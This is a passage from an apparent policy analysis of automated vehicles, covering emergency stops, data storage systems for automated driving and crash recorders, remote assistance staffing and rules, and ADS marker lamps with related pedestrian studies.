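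In such an emergency, being able to get out matters as much as being able to stop. Automatic doors must unlock automatically when it is safe, and passengers must have some way to leave once the vehicle is stationary. If the service relies on remote operators, the passenger must also be able to call one by audio and video. An operator who can see the smoke could then help, but the passenger should not have to persuade the operator before the car begins to stop.

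Harder braking can endanger the people inside. Where no specific traffic rules apply, the regulation normally limits vehicles carrying standing or unbelted passengers to a combined horizontal acceleration of 2.4 m/s², though it allows more when an emergency justifies it. At 50 km/h, a shuttle braking at that rate needs 40 metres to stop, compared with 24 at 4 m/s². If every passenger had a button that triggered full braking instantly, any one of them could throw the others to the floor.

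Emergency responders have less direct control. The regulation requires the vehicle to interact safely with emergency personnel and requires the manufacturer to write instructions for public authorities in case of failures. But its performance requirements, as adopted in 2022, do not include an exterior stop control. A firefighter may have to reach a remote operator, who can then request the manoeuvre. If that took 20 seconds, a car moving at 30 km/h would travel about 170 metres, far enough to drive over a hose or into an accident scene.

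An external button would be faster, but anyone on the pavement could press it and harass the passenger in the stopped taxi. A control that only responders could unlock would reduce this risk, but every fire crew would need the means to unlock it and would have to know where it is on each model. Standardising its position would probably help more than adding functions.

Responders may also need to move a vehicle that has stopped in their way. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the EU regulation allows manual driving at up to 6 km/h, including by remote control from within 10 metres and in sight of the vehicle. That speed is walking pace, so a remote operator can keep up on foot.

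### Cars without a steering wheel or pedals

Without a wheel or pedals, there is no question of how hard someone must pull to take over, but the occupants depend on the stop request. The US definition of "manually operated driving controls" covers controls that an occupant uses for real-time, sustained control of steering, speed or both. A stop button does not seem to qualify, because pressing it once is not sustained control, so a manufacturer could presumably provide one without changing the vehicle's legal category.

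Whether an automated vehicle has manual controls affects which safety rules apply. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* (March 2026) proposed exempting automated vehicles without manual controls from the requirement to display the selected gear. The display prevents drivers from choosing the wrong gear, and these vehicles have no driver. Automated vehicles with manual controls would still have to display the gear.

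Under a separate EU arrangement, vehicles that offer both full manual driving and driving without supervision may switch between the two only when stationary. A passenger therefore cannot take over by pulling the wheel at speed, and the system cannot hand control to her on a motorway. This avoids nearly all the difficulties of a handover while moving, but the vehicle must stop whenever she wants to drive.

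### The record of who was in control

Investigators need a record that the car makes automatically, because a driver may misremember whether the automation was on or have a reason to lie. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out that in a crash with no human driver, the automated system could be the only direct source of information about what happened.

The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), as UN rules call it, mainly records events that show who or what was driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, these include when a driving feature is switched on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions the feature can handle, and when the feature starts its fallback response. The EU regulation for driverless vehicles also covers requests to and from remote operators, emergency manoeuvres, failures and detected collisions.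 For each event, the vehicle must store the date, time and position, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason.

A crash recorder, or event data recorder, stores data on how the vehicle was moving and what its safety equipment was doing around the time of a crash.

| | Crash recorder | DSSAD |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | The physical events around a crash | Changes in who or what is driving, and related events |
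| When it records | When a crash or similar event triggers it | Whenever a listed event occurs, with or without a crash |
| Date and time | Left out | Included |
| What it helps to establish | How the crash happened | Whether a human or the system had control |

The crash recorder rule on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also excludes the vehicle's location and information about the driver. The two records therefore need to be linked. Under the EU regulation, anyone who retrieves the crash data from a driverless vehicle with such a recorder must also be able to retrieve the control events from at least the last 30 seconds. Each event is marked with the time before the crash instead of the date, which protects the owner's privacy. If there were no control events in those 30 seconds, the data must at least show when the system last went on or off since the vehicle started. Otherwise, the crash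 data could fail to show that the system had been driving for the past hour without a control event.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025) reports that UN delegates endorsed guidance on the DSSAD in June 2025. The drafters have since moved it into an annex of the new regulation. The guidance also calls for continuous data on the vehicle's movement and sensors around a collision, so the two recorders may become less distinct. A UN working party agreed that the DSSAD's main purpose is to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control. Others may use the data to decide liability, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that this was not the primary aim.

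### Reading a log

Suppose a Level 3 car hits a barrier at roadworks, and its driver tells the police that the car was driving itself. The car's log contains four entries.

| Time | Event | In control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 17:02:10 | System switched on | System |
| 17:31:40 | Takeover request, because of roadworks | System |
| 17:31:46 | Driver steers and the system switches off | Driver |
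| 17:31:49 | Collision detected | Driver |

The driver was wrong about who had control at the time of the crash. The system had driven for almost half an hour and kept driving for six seconds after it issued a takeover request, but she took control by steering three seconds before the crash. EU rules for driverless vehicles allow each recorded time to be off by one second. With the same tolerance here, she would have taken control between one and five seconds before the crash, so she would still have been in control when it happened.

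The log is not enough to determine whether the crash was her fault. She took over with about four seconds of the normal ten-second period left, and people who have just resumed driving often steer unsteadily. Investigators would also want to know whether the car issued the takeover request as soon as it detected the roadworks, and where it was heading when she took hold of the wheel. The crash recorder could help establish the car's direction.

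The evidence is much less clear if the log shows the takeover and the crash in the same second. The EU regulation requires such records to show which event came first, but drivers who took over 0.9 seconds and 0.02 seconds before a crash could have identical logs. The operator in the Tempe crash began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. A record that listed her as the driver from that moment would be accurate but would explain almost nothing about why the pedestrian died.

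### When the system switches off just before a crash

In 2022, NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, as part of its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before the first impact. Someone who looked only at the moment of impact could have concluded that Autopilot was not involved in many of these crashes, even though it had been steering and controlling the speed until it was too late for the driver to do much.

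A system may switch off just before a crash because the driver brakes at the last moment or because it can no longer handle the situation, so the timing alone does not show that Tesla designed the system to avoid blame. Whatever the reason, investigators need to look further back, as NHTSA's crash-reporting order does. For driver assistance, the order covers sufficiently serious crashes, such as those in which someone died or an airbag went off, if the automation was in use at any point in the previous 30 seconds. That window is a sensible way to decide which crashes to examine, but it can't determine fault, since a driver could switch the system off, drive badly for 20 seconds and crash within it.

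Partial overrides are harder to record. In the Benavides case, a Tesla driver had his foot on the accelerator while Autopilot was on, and the jury divided the blame between him and the company. A record of that situation would need to show separately who controlled the steering and who controlled the speed, because a single choice between "human" and "system" could not describe it.

The DSSAD would not have resolved these cases, because UN delegates intended it for automated driving systems, not driver assistance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a representative of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, argued that driver assistance would need such a record too, and that China's representative raised the same question. The recorder group's co-chair offered to advise on one. The case for such a record is strong, because a Level 2 driver shares control with the car whenever the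 system is on, which makes it harder to reconstruct which of them did what.

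## How one person supervises several machines from a distance

Companies that run driverless taxis still employ people to help the vehicles from a distance. In remote monitoring, a person watches one or more vehicles for signs of trouble. In remote assistance, a person gives a vehicle advice or permission while its own system keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes.

A remote monitor has to watch for problems unprompted, so her attention fades, as anyone's does when watching a reliable machine. A remote assistant can wait for a vehicle to request help, but she gets no request when the vehicle's software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision. A remote driver needs a fast, unbroken connection and can drive only one vehicle at a time. Companies that want one person to support many vehicles have therefore mostly chosen remote assistance.

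### One request for help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. Senator Markey's office (2026) published their replies. In an example from the robotaxi company Motional, a car stops at a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls and sends an agent in Las Vegas a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice in a row to get round a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if its own system finds it safe.

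Waymo's cars request help even when they could proceed with confidence. Tangermann reports in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* that a remote agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and may choose a lane or propose a path. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve most requests themselves before the agent answers. It also described a car that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

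| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The car detects that it is unsure | It is wrong without being unsure, and never asks |
| It sends images and a question | The connection is slow or fails |
| An agent picks up the request | Every agent is busy |
| The agent looks and answers | The cameras miss something, or the agent misjudges the scene |
| The car checks the advice and acts or refuses | The scene has changed, or the car cannot tell that the answer is wrong |

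Network delay is usually the smallest part of the wait for remote help. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 40 km/h travels less than three metres in 250 milliseconds. But Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", and the same car travels 56 metres in five seconds, so it has to handle anything urgent by itself.

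Remote driving is more sensitive to delay because every correction of the steering or brakes arrives late. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may take direct control of a car. They may do so only as a last resort, from a standstill and never above 10 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

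A Waymo agent sees a small area for a few seconds, on a street the agent may never have visited, and doesn't know what happened there a minute earlier. The plant operators Bainbridge described arrived early to get a feel for the process, but a Waymo agent helps one car and then returns to a pool to wait for the next.

If the connection fails, Motional's cars perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Aurora requires its driverless trucks to stay safe even if no specialist responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Vehicles that can reach a safe place alone need human helpers to finish some trips but not to avoid a crash, so these arrangements only partly support the view of Markey's staff that the vehicles depend on those helpers.

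### When the advice is wrong

All seven companies told Senator Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. His office contrasts this with an NTSB finding that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

The car's ability to reject human advice protects against some mistakes better than others. The car can reject a path that crosses a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. But when it requests help because it cannot interpret something, it has little basis for rejecting the answer, so human advice has the most influence in these cases.

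Markey's staff ask whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection delayed the images, but they don't know either answer. It is also unclear how many similar violations involved remote advice. SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) mentions reports of more than 20 Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Austin and six in Atlanta. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of the company's vehicles over the problem, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

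### How many vehicles one person can support

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate, called fan-out, of how many machines one person can manage:

machines per person = *t*(alone) / *t*(help) + 1

Here *t*(alone) is how long a machine can run before it needs help, and *t*(help) is how long each intervention takes. Suppose a taxi drives for 870 seconds on average and then needs 30 seconds of help. The formula gives 870 / 30 + 1 = 30 taxis. While one taxi drives alone, the worker has exactly enough time to help the other 29.

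This works only if the taxis need help one at a time. In practice, two may need help at once while at other times none does, and the worker cannot save her idle minutes for later. The table shows a standard queueing model's results for one worker, assuming that requests arrive at random and take a randomly varying time that averages 30 seconds.

| Taxis per worker | Share of requests that have to wait | Average wait per request | Share of time the worker is busy |
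|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 4 seconds | 17% |
| 10 | 30% | 12 seconds | 33% |
| 15 | 46% | 23 seconds | 49% |
| 20 | 61% | 40 seconds | 64% |
| 30 | 87% | 117 seconds | 88% |

With 30 taxis, a request waits an average of about two minutes for help that takes half a minute. A passenger in a taxi parked at the kerb might hardly mind, but a taxi stopped in a traffic lane could block a bus or an ambulance. The number of taxis one person can safely supervise therefore depends on where they wait as well as how often they request help.

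The model also leaves out the time a worker needs to understand each new situation. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, examined this with simulated drones. When they allowed for queues, the time operators needed to reorient themselves, and delays caused by lost awareness of the situation, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67 per cent. Lost awareness was the main cause, and it reduced capacity by 36 per cent even when the operator intervened only by exception, which resembles remote assistance. A cut of 67 per cent would reduce the example's 30 taxis to ten, although drones on a mission differ from taxis in a city.

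Far fewer requests have to wait when a pool of workers shares them. In the same model, 46 per cent of requests wait when one worker handles 15 taxis, but fewer than 5 per cent wait when ten workers share 150. This is a good reason for Waymo to return its agents to a common pool instead of assigning each a fixed group of cars.

Pooling does little when one event affects many vehicles at once. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars met thousands of dark traffic lights. The company said the cars could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes asked an agent to confirm. It said the surge of requests created a backlog that added to the congestion. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that the city has since gone to Washington with its complaints about the outage and about traffic jams on 4 July.

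Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of available taxis, bring in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. Having fewer taxis on the road limits later requests but does not help taxis already stuck at a junction. Companies need enough spare remote staff for the worst hour, or cars that can cope with a common problem without remote help.

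### What companies have disclosed

The most informative staffing figures came from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, in November 2023. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complex urban areas. The company also said that a session began every four to five miles and that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. At 2 to 4 per cent, the fan-out formula gives 25 to 50 cars per person, so Cruise kept some capacity in reserve.

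None of the seven companies gave Markey a comparable account, and all declined to disclose how often people help their vehicles. The table combines their letters with figures his staff obtained later.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Can staff move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140, at worst 500 | No |
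| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | It can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | No |

Waymo's 2 mph function would move a stopped car from a fast lane to the shoulder. Only a specialist team in the United States may operate it, and Waymo says it has used the function only in training.

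Waymo treats its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, but its public figures allow an estimate. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. When some of the vehicles are parked, there are fewer in service per agent.

The same page says that Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent works. If they began sessions as often per mile as Cruise's cars did, each agent would receive about 75 requests an hour, one every 48 seconds. An agent could keep up if each request took only a few seconds, which the company says is typical. The staffing figures are therefore consistent with either frequent or rare requests for help.

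Working conditions vary too. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks, whereas May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo assesses its agents on the accuracy and speed of their answers, and suspends an agent's certification after a mistake. Measuring speed makes sense when cars are waiting, but it could discourage agents from taking a second look at a confusing scene. None of the companies published data on how errors change over a shift, which would be better evidence than shift length.

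### Rules for remote operators

The European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles define a "remote intervention operator", who is not allowed to drive the vehicle. The operator may switch the system on or off, tell it to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, change the route or help passengers. The operator may also confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, but only while it is stationary. Once the vehicle has stopped, the operator may ask the system to move it to a better place nearby at walking pace.

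Motional's example would fit these rules fairly well because the car stops before requesting help, but Tesla's direct control would not. If a company relies on such an operator, its vehicles must have cameras covering both the cabin and the surroundings, and the operator must be able to open powered doors remotely. Motional's agents have no access to interior cameras, which protects passengers' privacy but prevents agents from seeing that someone has collapsed.

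The EU definition does not limit how many vehicles one operator may support. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* left that definition unchanged in March 2026. The amendment lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, but only for automated valet parking. Staffing ratios will matter more if the European Commission later lifts the limit for taxis.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor must respond when the vehicle signals a problem but does not have to watch it continuously. Naming a responsible person makes it easier to determine who should have acted, but does not give that person more time to act.

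California updated its automated vehicle rules in April 2026. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), manufacturers must submit a safety case that covers at least 14 areas, and their vehicles need a two-way voice link for emergencies. Local officials can also send an electronic message that closes an area to automated vehicles, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. If one worker needed 30 seconds to redirect each of 20 cars, the job would take ten minutes, so manufacturers will need a single command that reaches every car. Some manufacturers must also report vehicles that become immobilised, which should give the state evidence of how well remote assistance works under pressure.

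The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026, with a mandatory version to take effect in 2032. While drafting it, member states agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who need not be on board. A master remains responsible for the ship between requests for help, unlike a robotaxi agent, who answers a question and moves on. In open water, the master may also have many minutes to respond to a problem, but a large ship takes far longer to stop than a car.

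### Whether a driverless service should disclose its helpers

Markey argues that companies advertising the safety of their automation should tell the public how much it relies on people. He has called for federal oversight of remote staff, as Axios reports in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Concern about Waymo's Philippine staff is bipartisan. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, asked the transport department to investigate them, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

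The companies reply that they have not hidden their use of remote helpers. Waymo described its system publicly in 2024 and compared it to phoning a friend, and Aurora says it has discussed remote assistance in public since 2019. But they withhold the numbers. Waymo argues that publishing them would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and that the raw count of requests means little because its cars resolve most of them alone. May Mobility adds that companies measure requests differently, so comparisons could mislead.

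A car that asks for help whenever it is slightly uncertain would ask more often than one that drives on confidently and is sometimes wrong. If regulators or customers judged companies by how seldom their cars asked for help, engineers would have a reason to make the cars ask less, even when asking is safer.

But this is an argument for better measures, not for secrecy. A regulator could define what counts as a request and require every company to report how many requests the car resolved alone, how often it acted on human advice, how often that advice was wrong and how long cars waited at the busiest times. Motional has already shown that a company can publish some of this. It told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. The claim of commercial harm is more plausible for staffing plans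 and detailed logs, which a regulator could examine in confidence.

An agent's location matters less than the political argument suggests. Working from the Philippines adds a tenth of a second of delay, while an agent needs seconds to understand a scene. Knowledge of traffic law where the cars drive is a stronger concern, because Waymo's Philippine agents, about half of its remote staff, need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo says it trains them on the local road rules. Publishing error rates for each centre would show whether that training is enough.

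## How a vehicle tells people outside that it is driving itself

A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is easy to recognise as automated. It is harder to tell whether a private car is driving itself, because someone sits behind the wheel either way. A pedestrian who sees that person watching a film cannot know whether the system is driving or the driver has stopped paying attention.

An external display is any light, text or sound that signals a vehicle's status or intention to people outside it. A status signal shows that the automated system is driving, and an intention signal shows what the vehicle is about to do, such as stop for someone at a crossing. Ordinary cars have used direction indicators as intention signals for decades, but they needed no status signal because a human was always driving.

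Regulators have concentrated on status signals, which show whether a vehicle is driving itself, and particularly on the ADS marker lamp, a blue-green exterior lamp that shines while an automated driving system is in control. A police officer who sees someone at the wheel holding a phone can use a status signal to find out who is driving, but a pedestrian about to cross mainly needs to know whether the car will stop, which the signal does not show.

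### Why the lamp is blue-green

In 2011, while Nevada was developing rules for automated driving, people debated whether self-driving cars should have a special external signal. Smith recalls that Bruce Breslow, then director of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, called this signal the "Bresbulb".

SAE International issued J3134, a specification for a lamp that shows a vehicle is driving itself, in May 2019. The current version, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), dates from December 2025 and covers the lamp's performance, installation and switching. It is a recommended practice, so it has no legal force unless a regulator adopts it.

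NHTSA explains the choice of colour largely by elimination. Red already means braking, amber means turning, white is used for headlamps, and emergency vehicles flash blue or red, according to Infobae's *Carros autónomos podrían ser identificados por el color de su luz* (2026). The agency also cites studies, collected in J3134, suggesting that people recognise an automated vehicle more easily if its lamp has a colour of its own.

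Plain green would be a poor choice because a pedestrian could take it as permission to cross. In *Color and Animation Preferences for a Light Band eHMI* (2020), Dey, Habibovic and colleagues asked 400 people online about light bands in five colours on a car that was giving way, and found that respondents considered cyan neutral. This suits a lamp that should show that the car is driving itself without inviting anyone to step into the road. However, people with severe red-green colour blindness can confuse some shades of blue-green with white.

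Mercedes was the first car maker allowed to use the lamps in the United States. In December 2023 it announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lamps in the headlights, tail lights and door mirrors of cars with Drive Pilot. California's permit covered only test cars, not cars sold to customers. Infobae reports that Mercedes used five cars in California between 2023 and 2025 to study how other drivers reacted. Nevada approved the lamps for production cars from the 2026 model year, but the revised S-Class came without Drive Pilot.

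With only five cars, Mercedes could find out whether drivers reacted badly to an unfamiliar light, but could hardly find out whether the public would learn what it meant. The company seems to accept this. SlashGear's *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars* reports that Mercedes told regulators the lamps would be useful if people were taught their meaning before the lamps became common.

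### The American proposal

On 23 October 2026 NHTSA proposed adding the lamps to Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108, which governs vehicle lighting. Smith notes that the existing standard allows an additional lamp only if it does not impair the effectiveness of the required ones. The proposal would give manufacturers a definite specification to meet. The public had until 25 November to comment under docket NHTSA-2026-1519.

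A manufacturer that chose to fit the lamps would put one or two on each of the vehicle's four sides. Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that each would sit at least 15 inches (38 centimetres) above the ground and be visually separate from other lights. A single front or rear lamp would go on the vehicle's centreline, and a pair would have to match in height and spacing. The lamps would shine steadily and switch on and off together. They could be no brighter than the parking lamps, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*.

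NHTSA would also forbid manufacturers from adding more cyan lights along the body. This rule and the requirement for a steady light would prevent manufacturers from using the status lamp to signal what the car is about to do, for example by making it pulse when the car gives way.

The lamps could shine only while the automated system is driving and nobody in the vehicle has to watch the road. They would stay off during driver assistance, even hands-free driver assistance. But they would look the same at Level 3, where the person must stay ready to take over, and at Level 4, where the person may sleep. An officer who saw someone asleep in a vehicle with its lamps lit would know that the system was driving, but would have to recognise the model to know whether sleeping was allowed.

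A takeover request creates another uncertainty, because the system is still driving when it prompts the user to start watching the road. NHTSA wants the lamps off as soon as someone is expected to monitor the driving, and manufacturers could disagree about whether that happens at the request or at the handover. The handover seems the better choice, because the lamps would then go out when the person starts driving.

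#### What an unlit lamp means

A lit lamp shows that the system is driving. Because a driverless car without the lamps would still be legal, an observer who sees no light can't tell whether a person is driving or the manufacturer left the lamps out. An officer who stops a driver for watching a film would still have to ask which system the car has and whether it was on.

Requiring the lamps would remove most of this ambiguity, though for many years the requirement would apply only to new cars. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) reports that NHTSA has not quantified any safety benefit and considers its information insufficient to justify a requirement. The agency cites an international survey in which more than 80 per cent of drivers wanted a lamp to identify automated vehicles, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).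 The survey is evidence that drivers want this information, but it does not show that having it would make anyone drive or walk more safely.

An optional standard is a reasonable response to weak evidence because it ensures that any lamps manufacturers fit look alike, and it lets researchers compare similar cars with and without them. But if few manufacturers fit the lamps, the public will see them too rarely to learn what they mean, and the results will give regulators little evidence of how a universal signal would work.

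### The UN draft

A UN task force has been working on a regulation for the same lamps, with much of the drafting done by GTB, an international group of vehicle-lighting experts. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a set of specifications from June, required front and rear lamps on automated cars, buses, trucks and light four-wheeled vehicles. Side lamps were mandatory or optional depending on the vehicle's length. By September, GTB had changed the wording so that the requirements applied only if a vehicle had the lamps. It had also added a tentative statement that the lamps could still be prohibited.

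The table compares the American proposal with the UN drafts. The brightness figures come from the June specifications and are in candela, the unit for how much light a lamp sends in a given direction.

| | NHTSA's proposal | UN drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Are lamps compulsory? | No | Yes in June, no in September |
| Front brightness | No brighter than parking lamps | 50 to 300 candela by day, 10 to 125 at night |
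| Rear brightness | No brighter than parking lamps | 20 to 120 candela by day, 4 to 42 at night |
| Minimum height | 38 cm | 25 cm |
| Side lamps | One or two on each side | Depends on the length of the vehicle |
| When they shine | While the system drives and nobody is expected to watch the road | While the system performs the driving task |

The American limit allows a cyan lamp to be no brighter than a parking lamp, which mainly makes a vehicle visible in the dark, so the cyan lamp could be hard to see in strong sun. GTB's separate brightness ranges for day and night deal with this better, but they require the car to switch between them automatically, and the September draft still listed the definition of day and night as an open question.

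The June specifications also prohibit manual switching of the lamp. This matters for enforcement because a driver who could turn it on herself could easily use her phone at the wheel without attracting attention.

Another open question is how the lamps should work next to direction indicators. UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a proposal submitted to the task force in September, would let the two share a position if the marker lamp goes out on the side where the indicator is flashing, which makes the amber light easier to see. But a cyclist on that side would see the blue-green lamp go out just as the car prepared to turn, and might think a human had taken over. The arrangement also appears to conflict with NHTSA's requirement that all the lamps switch on and off together, so a manufacturer might need different software for the two markets.

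#### Trailers

A trailer can hide the rear lamps of the truck pulling it. In November GTB proposed putting foldable reflective markers on the sides and back of heavy trailers to signal automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The markers would not need to be connected to the truck's electrical system, so a haulier could use any trailer on an automated trip between two depots.

A folding reflector is convenient, but it cannot change when the truck's driving mode does. If a human driver took over halfway, the marker would still show until someone stopped and folded it away. It could identify a trailer on an automated trip, but not show whether a human or the system was driving at a given moment. Unlike a lamp, it also depends on other vehicles' headlights at night.

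#### Status in November 2026

The lamp regulation has fallen behind the driving rules it was supposed to accompany. In October 2025, Japan's expert urged the UN working party on lighting to have the lamp rules ready by mid-2026, when Regulation 185 on automated driving was due. Countries adopted Regulation 185 on time, but the lighting task force's March report, UNECE's *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2026), had left several technical issues unresolved. These included questions from Japan about whether the lamps comply with the Vienna Convention, an international road-traffic treaty.

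Discussion continued after the working party's session of 20 to 23 October 2026. On 16 November GTB submitted further points on brightness, side lamps and the American proposal, and the task force scheduled another meeting for 26 November. One point is about using the marker lamp in place of daytime running lamps. Daytime running lamps must reach at least 400 candela, but the marker lamp may not exceed 300, so one lamp could not meet both requirements as drafted.

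Even if countries adopted a text immediately, the usual six-month notification period would delay its entry into force until well after January 2027, when Regulation 185 is due to take effect. The first vehicles approved under that regulation may therefore have no common UN lamp to show that they are driving themselves.

### Police and emergency crews

The case for a status lamp is strongest for people who deal with the vehicle in an official capacity, such as police. An officer watching traffic sees a car for only a few seconds, which is too short to identify the model and recall what its systems can do. A lamp could keep her from stopping a driver who is legally watching a film, and could help her notice one who keeps watching after the lamp has gone out. The car's record of whether the person or the system was driving is more precise, but she cannot read it from the roadside.

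For a firefighter, a lit lamp on a stationary car would be a warning that the car may move off by itself. It would also be a sign that waving at the person in the driver's seat may not work, and that the crew should contact the company's remote staff instead. The September proposal to the UN task force lists easier enforcement and smooth passage for emergency vehicles among its reasons for the lamps.

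Visibility from every side matters for this use, because a police car may approach from behind and a firefighter from the pavement. In October 2025, GTB's expert outlined a draft to the working party on lighting. The chair and the experts from France, Japan and the European parts suppliers' association supported 360-degree visibility for the police and for all road users, including pedestrians, according to the session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs.

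A lamp is less reliable after a crash, because the impact may have broken it or cut its power. A robotaxi whose lamp has failed can still have a working motor, so an unlit lamp does not prove that the vehicle is safe to approach. Fire crews would still need a way to immobilise it.

### How people behave around a car with no driver

Researchers can study these encounters without an automated car by hiding the human driver. For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) dressed a driver in a costume that looked like an empty car seat and trained him to drive like an automated system. They filmed and then surveyed 67 people who encountered the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver but generally managed the encounter smoothly. They had trouble when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out.

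*Interaction between Pedestrians and Automated Vehicles* (2018), by Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues, reports a Dutch experiment that tested labels more directly. Twenty-four people stood beside a closed road while a car approached. Someone in the passenger seat steered it with a joystick, and the person in the driver's seat watched the road or read a newspaper. On some runs the car carried "self-driving" signs. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the smallest gap people would accept for crossing, or in how stressed they felt. Most participants still said afterwards that the car's appearance had influenced them.

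Marking a car as automated may not change how other drivers respond to it on motorways. Fuest, Feierle and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways*, put 40 drivers in a simulator with automated cars that strictly obeyed the traffic rules. Participants met marked and unmarked cars at roadworks, in a traffic jam and during a lane change. The marking made no measurable difference to how they drove or how they rated the automated car's behaviour.

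All three studies are small, and none could rule out modest effects. People were also meeting the vehicles for the first time or nearly so. A lamp has no effect on someone who does not know what it means, and people may need dozens of encounters to learn what to expect before they change their behaviour.

#### The Chinese survey

A larger survey, which China submitted to the UN task force in November 2026, covered 4,865 people in 26 provinces. It found that 83.6 per cent supported marker lamps on automated vehicles. Respondents preferred a dedicated lamp to other methods and prioritised making it visible from behind. Only 26.1 per cent would pay more for the vehicle.

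Most respondents expected to be more careful around an automated vehicle. Among pedestrians, 72.3 per cent would hesitate on seeing one, while 78.1 per cent of cyclists agreed they would slow down and 64.0 per cent of drivers agreed they would change lanes to keep away.

These are statements about behaviour, and the Dutch participants show how far such statements can differ from what people do. The statements also support the lamp less than the headline figure suggests. Hesitating makes a pedestrian somewhat safer if the car is not going to stop, but if it has already stopped for her, she only delays them both. Drivers who changed lanes to avoid every car with a lit lamp would face the added risk of changing lanes. If people did behave this way, regulators would need to know whether the lamp prevented more crashes than it caused.

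### Whether the car should announce its intentions

Many designers have proposed going further, with text, symbols or moving lights that show pedestrians that the car will stop. Laboratory studies generally find that such displays help when they work correctly. De Clercq, Dietrich and colleagues (2019), in *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*, put 28 people in a virtual street and asked them to hold down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. When a car was giving way, they felt safe for more of the time if it had a display, whether front brake lights, a moving light, a smile or the word "WALK". The word was the only display that people seemed to understand without having to learn it.

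In *A Longitudinal Video Study on Communicating Status and Intent*, Faas, Kao and Baumann (2020) showed 34 pedestrians videos of self-driving vehicles in three sessions. Participants benefited from a display of the vehicle's status, and benefited more when it also showed that the vehicle intended to give way. The effects lasted or grew over the sessions, which suggests that novelty was not the main cause. However, participants risked nothing by trusting the display, because they were only watching videos.

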